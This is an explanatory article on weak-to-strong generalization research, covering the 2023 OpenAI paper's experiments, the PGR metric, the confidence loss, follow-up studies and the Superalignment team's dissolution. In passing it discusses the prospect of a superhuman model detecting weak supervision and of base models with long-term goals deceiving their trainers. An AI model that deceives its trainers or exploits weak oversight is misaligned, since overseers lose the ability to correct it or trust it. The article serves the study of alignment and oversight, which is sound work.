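# Weak-to-strong generalization research after OpenAI's Superalignment team was dissolved

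## The problem of supervising a stronger model, and how progress on it is measured

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong AI model, trained on labels from a weaker model, performs better than the weaker model. Researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expect to face later, when people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the term in December 2023 in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). OpenAI dissolved the team five months later. How the research fared after that is harder to establish and depends partly on what one measures.

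### Training from human feedback

Alignment, as these researchers use the word, means steering an already capable model to do what people want. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, can write fluently and still fail to follow a simple instruction. Developers correct this largely with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjust the original model by trial and error so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model.

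The procedure works well when the raters comparing answers can tell good ones from bad ones. When they cannot, the reward model learns their mistakes and training passes them on to the assistant. If raters tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the assistant is trained towards giving confident wrong answers.

Burns and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. This was a thought experiment in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 programmers were using AI to produce code in that volume. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a large set of tools for JavaScript programmers, to the programming language Rust,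 much of it with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner, puts the output at a million lines in less than two weeks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, every commit (a saved batch of changes) had to pass two adversarial reviews. Because this was a port, anyone can also compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, a check that is missing from the 2023 example and would be missing for any wholly new program of that size.

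### A small model in place of the human

In 2023, researchers could not test how well people supervise a broadly superhuman model, because none existed. Earlier work had either treated the problem in theory and toy examples or studied people supervising models weaker than themselves. Burns and colleagues proposed an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman system. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can check how well the supervision works.

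For example, a model might receive simple science questions, each with a proposed answer, and classify each answer as right or wrong. The experiment then has three steps.

1. The experimenters split the questions in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels the second half, with some mistakes. In the 2023 experiments on language tasks these weak labels were probabilities, so the supervisor might give an answer a 70% chance of being right.
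2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. It never trains on the correct ones.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the same large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on this task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

All three models are then tested on the same questions, none of which appeared in their training data. This procedure is still standard. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, sets out the same three steps before proposing changes to the second.

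It is not obvious that the student should ever beat its supervisor, because training rewards it for agreeing with the weak labels, including the wrong ones. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get the same score. The student might do better if it already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and only needs a signal about which task to apply it to, an idea called elicitation. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. On this view, the student can use what it already knows to get hard cases right.

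The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, puts the same idea in Bayesian terms. The training data favour the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb over the truth, because those rules fit the labels better. But the large model's prior, its leaning before this training, favours the truth more strongly, and limited training may not overcome it. Oddly, the method therefore depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting the supervisor's labels, which is what it is trained to do.

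The analogy can be tested with any pair of models and no human participants, so experiments are quick and need only modest hardware. Burns and colleagues list two reasons it may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, having learned from human writing, whereas today's large models have had no special practice at predicting what small models say. Future models may therefore be much more likely to copy their supervisors. Second, the large models in these experiments learned from text in which people had already discussed many of the test tasks competently. This may have made the knowledge unusually easy to draw out, and superhuman knowledge would not appear in such text.

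### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks and models, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the strong student 75%, and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the ceiling. It can also be negative, if the student does worse than its supervisor, or greater than 1, if the student beats the ceiling.

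Now suppose the supervisor scores 79% and the ceiling is 80%. A student at 79.5% has a PGR of 0.5, a student at 78% has −1, and a student at 81% has 2. On a test of 1,000 questions, these students differ by at most 30 answers, and the sampling error on a score near 80% is about 1.3 percentage points. If the other two scores are treated as exact, the resulting error in PGR is about 0.06 when the gap is 20 points, but about 1.3 when the gap is one point, which is large enough to make the measurement worthless.

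This problem appears in published results. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) ran the three steps with small open models on four benchmarks. The rows below come from their baseline, plain fine-tuning on weak labels, with accuracy converted to percentages.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
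| MMLU (exam questions) | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | 40.4 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 0.554 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 0.239 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | 11.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | −2.432 |
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 79.0 | 67.2 | 84.2 | −2.250 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | 89.4 | 86.6 | 89.1 | none |

PGR suits cases like the first row, where the gap is 19 points and the student closes over half of it. In the second row, PGR is 0.239, but the student improved on its supervisor by less than half a percentage point. The third and fourth rows have nearly the same PGR, though one student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor and the other almost 12 points below. In the last row, the supervisor scored above the ceiling, so the denominator is negative, and Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid.

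PGR also doesn't measure absolute performance. In the second row, even a student with a perfect PGR of 1 would still fail more than nine questions in ten.

Researchers have found partial remedies. One is to choose models with a wide gap, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at Anthropic. They picked a pair with a substantial gap and a supervisor that still did better than chance. Another is to leave out tasks with no gap, as EleutherAI did when it dropped four datasets on which all three models were practically perfect. Burns and colleagues reported the median across their language tasks, which limits the effect of outliers. Three tasks at 0.5 and one at −2.4 would average about −0.2, but their median would be 0.5. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain test accuracy in its main results to give more detail. A PGR quoted alone deserves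 some suspicion, and reporting the accuracy of all three models next to it would settle most of these ambiguities.

PGR has two further weaknesses, even with a wide gap and a large test. First, the ceiling is itself a trained model, and poor training lowers it. If the ceiling in the first worked example had reached only 78%, the same student would have had a PGR of 0.83 without improving. When Burns and colleagues gave a student an extra round of training on the text of the task, they gave the ceiling model the same round to keep the comparison fair. Second, PGR counts any gain, whatever its source. On a mathematics test that Wen and colleagues built, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so a method could score well by picking that answer and ignoring both the weak labels and the strong model's knowledge.

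Another objection is that PGR doesn't compare the weak-to-strong student with a strong model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a measure that does, the outperforming ratio. It divides the excess risk of a strong model trained on those limited labels by the excess risk of the weak-to-strong student, where excess risk is, roughly, the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make. A value below 1 means that training the strong model directly would have worked better. This ratio is more useful than PGR to anyone hoping to save on labelling, but it matters less for the original purpose. The correct labels in step 1 serve only to produce a supervisor of limited ability, and the tasks that worry alignment researchers would have no correct labels.

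The lack of correct labels also limits PGR. Without them, researchers cannot train the ceiling model or score the test, so they can use PGR to rank methods in a laboratory but not to confirm that one has worked on a superhuman model. EleutherAI concludes that even a model that happens to generalize in the desired direction needs checking against something more reliable than unaided human judgement.

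### Two ways to deal with a weak supervisor

Weak-to-strong methods try to influence what the student learns from poor supervision, whereas scalable oversight, an older line of work, tries to improve the supervision itself. For example, a human judge might ask one model to criticise another's answer, or break a hard task into parts small enough to check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Scalable oversight usually depends on answers being easier to check than to produce. When they aren't, it is much less effective, but weak-to-strong generalization could in principle still help.

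In the Alignment Forum post *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh describes the two as independent approaches to the same problem and urges researchers to combine them and test each against the other. The post also gives a practical reason why they had been studied separately. Oversight experiments need a weak model that can follow instructions and take part in a debate. Generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap between the weak and strong models is very wide, and the weakest supervisors in the 2023 paper, at about the level of GPT-2, were far less capable than oversight experiments require.

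Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, argued for using the two methods together in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). For instance, people could compare answers with AI assistance, and a strong reward model could then generalize from their improved judgements. He was wary of relying on generalization alone because, on tasks that nobody can evaluate, it requires what he called a "leap of faith on generalization", and a superhuman model would probably detect when its supervisors were taking that leap. He saw safer uses for weak-to-strong training, such as providing a second check on a model trained with scalable oversight.

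The term "weak-to-strong generalization" has no settled meaning. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, another Alignment Forum post, argues that the 2023 setup is a model of the oversight problem, useful for trying out methods, and should not be listed as one of those methods. The objection has some merit, because the term can refer to the phenomenon, to the three-step experiment or to techniques that improve the student's score, and one of these could advance while another stalled.

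### What would count as survival

Outsiders can observe four things: the people doing the work, the money and computing power set aside for it, the published results, and the use of the methods in training models that companies release. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Individual researchers are easy to follow by name, but it is hard to count how many people work on weak-to-strong generalization. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates between 2 and 20 full-time equivalents. The boundary of the field is also unclear, since the review lists a paper on scaling laws for scalable oversight under the same heading.

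Resources dedicated to this research are similarly hard to attribute. Alongside the 2023 paper, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced a $10 million grants programme. The programme covered superhuman alignment broadly, with particular interest in weak-to-strong generalization, so the full sum cannot be counted as funding for this research. Computing power is even harder to trace, because a company can promise it publicly without disclosing how it is allocated.

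Publications are plentiful partly because the experiment takes little compute. Guo and Yang used models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, whereas Burns and colleagues used models spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. There could therefore be many papers but almost no work on the very large gaps between supervisor and model that motivated the research.

The most demanding sign of progress is a method's use in deployed models. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (2023) said that if its findings never proved useful with present-day models, that would be evidence that the research was on the wrong track. It set the milestone of aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. It treated its own methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. Companies seldom publish complete training recipes, so a method could be in use without outsiders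 knowing. One of the few disclosed attempts at production scale, by Wen and colleagues with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

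## What OpenAI's 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tried weak-to-strong training on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT. In nearly every combination of models, the student did better than its supervisor. The gains varied widely, though, and were small on the ChatGPT data, the task closest to how companies align their models in practice. OpenAI released the paper on 14 December 2023, and Burns and colleagues gave an oral presentation of a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024.

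### Models and tasks

All the experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The smallest used about ten million times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, rather than GPT-2 itself, because the family does not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

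The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. The researchers turned all of them into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several questions, each paired with one proposed answer that the model had to label right or wrong. They balanced the two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. The model received the moves leading to a position and had to write out the best next move, so this was a small generative task rather than a classification task. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. The models had already seen many games in pretraining, all by players rated at least 1800, but those games record the moves people played, which are often not the best ones.

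For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own comparison data. Each example contains a conversation, two candidate replies and a human rater's preference between them. The reward model scores both replies, and the difference between the scores gives the probability that the rater preferred one to the other. They measured how often the reward model gave the rater's preferred reply the higher score, but did not use the reward models to train an assistant.

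The researchers could have chosen methods that happened to suit these particular tests, because they repeatedly checked results against the correct answers. To reduce this risk, they tuned their settings on smaller models and kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of development.

### Plain fine-tuning

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the weak labels and change nothing else. This worked better than one might have expected on the language tasks. In a talk OpenAI posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues said that a GPT-2-level model typically reached about 62% accuracy when trained on correct labels, and GPT-4 about 90%. When GPT-4 was trained on the GPT-2-level model's labels instead, it typically closed about half of that gap, which would put it at around 76%.

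PGR stayed above 20% on the language tasks even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor. It rose with supervisor size and with student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is the encouraging trend, because the gap between people and the models they supervise will presumably grow.

In chess, by contrast, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the gap between the two models was small, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR does not measure this harm because it compares the student's performance with its supervisor's, not with the student's own performance before fine-tuning.

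Reward modelling gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues could not explain why students did worse on reward modelling than on the language tasks.

Burns and colleagues concluded in the 2023 paper that ordinary RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work, but changed this to "may scale poorly" in the ICML version. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the experiments included neither human supervisors nor the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. A weak result from small models on one company's preference data is also limited evidence about how human raters would perform.

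### The confidence loss

The most successful change was a new term in the training objective. Plain fine-tuning rewards the student only for matching the supervisor. The confidence loss also rewards it for standing by its own predictions:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is a question with a proposed answer, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is right, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between a prediction and a target and is lowest when the two are equal. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts.

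Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, this is the same as training the student towards a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x).

Suppose the proposed answer is right, but the supervisor gives it a probability of only 0.3, while the student currently gives it 0.8. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. If α is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5, the student's prediction rounds to 1, so the blended target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This is close to the student's current 0.8, so the bad label hardly changes its prediction. With α at 0.5, the target would be 0.65, so the student would lose some confidence but still give the right answer.

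The auxiliary confidence loss can also reinforce the student's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which the method counts as 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student stays wrong. The method therefore helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. This may be why it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the students were smaller.

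The researchers raised α gradually from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns mostly from the weak labels at first, presumably long enough to pick up the task. The researchers also reset the threshold in every batch so that exactly half of the examples lay above it. If half of the examples in a batch scored above 0.6, a question at 0.55 would round to 0. This method uses the knowledge that half of the labels should be positive, and it is practical only when a task has few possible answers. The balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped considerably in a few cases.

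With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues also report nearly 80% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Plain fine-tuning had typically recovered about half the gap for that pair, so the improvement looks much smaller there. On some datasets, a supervisor with about 60% accuracy produced a student with almost 90%.

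The gains varied by task. In a talk in the week of the paper's release, Burns and colleagues said that the method brought large improvements on about three quarters of the 22 language tasks. It worsened results on two or three, mostly datasets on which larger models did no better even with correct labels. Even with a PGR of 80%, the student was weaker than GPT-4 normally is. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The confidence loss did not help with reward modelling. EleutherAI later found possible signs that a variant of this loss brought consistent improvement in open models.

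A listener at the February 2024 talk raised the more basic worry that encouraging the student to favour its own predictions over its supervisor's seems an odd way to pass on human intentions. Burns replied that he didn't think of the method as transferring good values from one model to another. In his view, the supervisor only has to communicate which behaviour is wanted, and the strong model supplies the competence. That answer holds only if the student's confident disagreements come from greater competence at the task rather than a different interpretation of it, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

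### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Alignment researchers had long discussed aligning highly capable models in small steps. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this in the weak-to-strong setup. They fine-tuned a second model on the first model's labels, had the second label new examples for a third, and repeated the process up to the largest model. Each chain had two intermediate models, and in chess each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

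Chess puzzles were a natural test for bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, because students did well when the gap between them and their supervisor was small and badly when it was large. In a hypothetical example, the first supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If each student recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling, the three students reach 28%, about 41% and about 56%. Training the largest model directly on the first supervisor's labels and recovering 10% of the gap would reach only 26%.

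Bootstrapping improved performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for larger students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off under plain fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments, though, bootstrapping produced only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping had less to offer on those tasks because PGR there did not fall as the gap widened. This is probably only part of the explanation, because in the invented example three steps with a PGR of 10% each would still reach about 31%, against 26% for one direct step. Perhaps the students passed on errors that were hard to correct in later steps, or perhaps the gain in reward modelling was too small to notice. In the ICML version, Burns and colleagues added a related question for future work, whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse",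 a deterioration that can occur when models train on other models' output.

### Extra training on the text of the task

For reward modelling, the best method was to train the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations before using any weak labels. The researchers tried this because they suspected that a base model might not clearly represent what makes one assistant reply better than another. The conversations included both good and bad replies, but the student wasn't told which ones raters preferred.

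This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Combined with stopping training at the best possible moment, it brought PGR to about 30–40%, close to the results in the other two settings. The researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct labels, which they call cheating, so the combined figure is an estimate of what a better stopping rule might achieve.

Some of the replies may also have come from people or from stronger models, so the student could have learned from text that was better than anything its supervisor could write. Burns and colleagues suggested collecting replies only from weaker models, but left this for future work.

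Many other ideas failed in preliminary tests. Neither restricting how far fine-tuning could change the student's weights nor adding random noise to the weak labels helped. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so the negative results are weak evidence against the methods.

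### When students copy their supervisors' mistakes

The student can outperform its supervisor only if it doesn't learn to copy it perfectly. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy, measured against the correct labels, often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. The student was learning to imitate the supervisor even on questions it had never seen, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model memorises particular examples.

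Stopping training at the best moment, again chosen using the correct labels, showed how much this lowered PGR. Compared with the end of training, PGR was about 15 points higher on the language tasks and about 5 points higher in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues said in their talk that more weak labels can sometimes lower PGR for the same reason. This is awkward because the usual remedy for poor labels is to collect more of them.

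Comparing how often a student agrees with its supervisor to the supervisor's accuracy also reveals copied mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60% of the test questions, a student that is always right will agree with it on exactly those 60%. A student that agrees on 70% must have repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. Under plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy in all three settings. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly by making students repeat fewer mistakes.

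Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to learn those errors and training rewards them for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for pretrained models to fit from limited data. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur set out to explain mathematically why students outperform their supervisors.

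If this is right, the kind of mistake a supervisor makes should matter as much as the number of mistakes. The researchers tested this with artificial supervisors on a set of science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a mid-sized model. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. This student did little better than its supervisor. The researchers then made weak labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels were, because random errors follow no pattern and the rule that best fits the data is still the true one.

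Human errors follow patterns. People who supervise a very capable model would probably misjudge the same kinds of work repeatedly, for example by approving code that looks tidy but contains a subtle flaw.

People are also likely to be reliable on easy cases and unreliable on hard ones. Burns and colleagues studied this situation by giving student models correct labels for easy examples only. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved the students' average performance, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Large models did better on the language tasks, where training on easy examples often gave good results overall.

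### How much the weak labels contributed

A listener at the December 2023 talk suggested that the weak labels may not be contributing much if GPT-4 can already do these tasks, and asked whether the student would do better ignoring them. Burns and colleagues answered that prompting without fine-tuning was competitive only for the very largest models, and that weak-to-strong training did significantly better for smaller ones.

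On seven of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples came close to fine-tuning them on correct labels in many cases. Prompting with the weak supervisor's labels gave worse results, but for the largest models it matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better still.

So the knowledge these tasks require was fairly easy to elicit from GPT-4. This supports the idea that supervision mainly has to elicit what a model has already learned, but it also makes the language results a weaker test of hard supervision. The chess results are a stronger reason for caution, because training on weak labels sometimes made a model perform worse than no training at all.

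Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning on weak labels made the right answer easier to read from the student's internal activations. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations without changing the model. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When the researchers first fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe's accuracy rose to 78%, even though the student's own outputs were noticeably less accurate. This points to a possible two-stage method, but the second stage would still need a way to find the right probe without correct labels.

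### Two disanalogies with the real problem

Burns and colleagues call the first of their two disanalogies imitation saliency. Future models may be able to copy people much more easily than these students could copy a small model. The students' difficulty in copying errors seems encouraging, but it may therefore not carry over to future models.

In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to the end of every question and asked the student for its own, so the student could match the weak labels just by repeating that verdict. Average PGR fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The 4.6% figure has an error margin of nearly 11 points, so it is hard to distinguish from zero, although the confidence loss still helped somewhat on several tasks. No real supervisor would hand over its answers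 like this, but the test removes almost the whole effect without changing the accuracy of the labels, which makes it the strongest reason in the paper for caution about the headline numbers.

The second disanalogy is pretraining leakage, the students' likely exposure to the test tasks in human writing. The researchers used image recognition to test whether weak-to-strong generalization can happen without it. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, and the students used two vision models from the DINO family. AlexNet recognised 56.6% of the test images correctly. A probe on the smaller DINO model reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of 57.8%. A probe on the larger model reached 64.2% and 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The DINO models were pretrained on images without category labels, so leakage cannot explain these gains. The test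 is still modest, since people recognise everyday objects well and the task is far from requiring superhuman knowledge.

The setup was simplified in other ways. In the February 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues pointed out that most of the tasks were classification tasks and that the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. They intended to extend the work to models that could reason in writing before answering.

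### The plan, its assumptions and the work left to do

According to the paper, the Superalignment team planned to align the first model capable of automating alignment research, check that model as well as possible, and then have it work on aligning stronger systems. The team did not expect people to supervise a vastly superhuman model directly. Weak-to-strong training was one candidate for aligning that first model, alongside RLHF and scalable oversight.

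This narrows the gap the methods have to cover. Burns and colleagues give the example of a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective compute, well within the range they had tested. The plan also depends on assumptions that the experiments did not test. Base models must not already have long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. Concepts people care about, such as honesty, must come naturally enough to the model that training can draw them out. Progress must be gradual enough to leave time to use moderately superhuman models for research. The researchers said they did not consider these assumptions safe by default.

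"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" ends with a long list of open problems in three areas: making the experiments more like the real situation, finding better methods, and understanding why the methods work. The table lists the main problems and what the 2023 work had already done on each.

| Open problem | Work in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Remove the two disanalogies | The AlexNet experiment and the artificial test of easy imitation |
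| Check whether human supervisors, such as third-grade pupils, give similar results | None |
| Extend the methods to complicated generative tasks | Single chess moves |
| Optimize an assistant against a weakly supervised reward model and see whether the reward model holds up | None |
| Find signs of good generalization that need no correct labels, such as consistent answers | The confidence loss; a consistency test on rephrased questions brought no improvement |
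| Explain why reward modelling goes so much worse than the language tasks | No explanation, though extra training on the text helped |
| Work out what makes a concept easy to elicit | Experiments with prompts and linear probes |
| Establish how different kinds of supervisor error affect the student | Artificial labels with equal accuracy and different errors |
| Estimate the student's error without correct labels | None |
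| Predict results across many orders of magnitude with scaling laws | Measurements across seven orders of magnitude |

Estimating a model's error without correct labels may matter most in practice, because developers would need to do this to decide whether to trust a particular model. When asked about this in December 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed checking how many different ways of generalizing fit the supervision equally well. If several fit but make very different predictions, developers should not trust the one they get.

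## The Superalignment team's resources and its end, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI launched the Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, leaving it little time to work on the problems it had listed. By late August, at least seven of the paper's twelve authors had left the company. People who knew the team's work said it was short of computing power well before its leaders resigned.

### The launch and the 20% pledge

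Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Their announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set the team the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. They admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer or control such a system and might not find one. They said a solution had to include enough evidence to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it worked.

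The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and have it work on aligning stronger systems, a plan that Burns and colleagues later repeated in their paper. To train the automated researcher, Sutskever and Leike proposed combining scalable oversight with research on how models generalize to tasks people can't supervise, which includes weak-to-strong generalization. The team also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside models, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them.

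OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means processing capacity, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. Weak-to-strong generalization was one of several lines of work, so it would have received only a fraction of that capacity even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the original team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the pledge was how OpenAI had recruited many of the people involved. He said the public commitment was meant to protect long-term safety research, because something else, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent.

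### Grants for outside researchers

OpenAI also offered money to researchers elsewhere. In a talk on 9 December 2023, Collin Burns, the paper's first author, announced $7 million in grants for superalignment research and more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work on the paper over the next year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved their funding into the grants programme, according to a note on the talk's transcript.

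The programme opened on 14 December, the day OpenAI released the paper, with a budget of $10 million. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes the programme as a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, but does not give his share of the money. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline.

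At those sizes, $10 million would pay for a hundred of the smallest grants or five of the largest. Even a small grant could fund a lot of weak-to-strong research, because the basic experiment runs on modest hardware.

Dropping the prizes meant losing money reserved for weak-to-strong generalization, since the grants were also open to work on interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty and several other topics. OpenAI put this research first among the directions it wanted to fund, so it may still have received as much as the prizes would have paid, or more. Only a breakdown of the awards by topic could show whether it did.

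The programme also depended on people who soon left. Aschenbrenner wrote on his website, For Our Posterity, that he was excited to have made it happen. He lost his job about two months after the deadline. OpenAI credits five of the paper's authors as contributors to the programme: Aschenbrenner, Burns, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever. All five had left by the end of August 2024. Their departures would not have affected money already paid out, but researchers with grants for weak-to-strong work lost their most obvious contacts at the company.

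### From the board crisis to the dissolution

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman and told him the news. The staff rebelled, and Altman soon returned. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing and stepped down from the board.

Sutskever remained an employee until the following May, and some reports said he was still leading the team remotely. People familiar with the team's work denied this in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation. They said that after Thanksgiving, in late November, Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. The weak-to-strong paper, which names him as an author, came out three weeks later. If they are right, the team had both of its leaders for less than five months.

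In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, the first departures among the authors. The Information first reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, but could not determine what either man had allegedly leaked. Izmailov had spent some time on the safety team but was working on reasoning by then.

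Aschenbrenner disputes the grounds for his dismissal. He told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he had sent the document to three outside researchers for comments, which he said was normal practice at OpenAI. When he pressed the company to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team a four-year horizon.

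He believes an earlier dispute mattered more. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. He also says a lawyer questioned him about his and the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company.

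OpenAI has said that Aschenbrenner's firing had nothing to do with the memo. It did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Aschenbrenner himself says the company had other complaints, including that he had not been forthcoming during its investigation. His account is detailed, but he is an interested party, and outsiders cannot check it against OpenAI's records.

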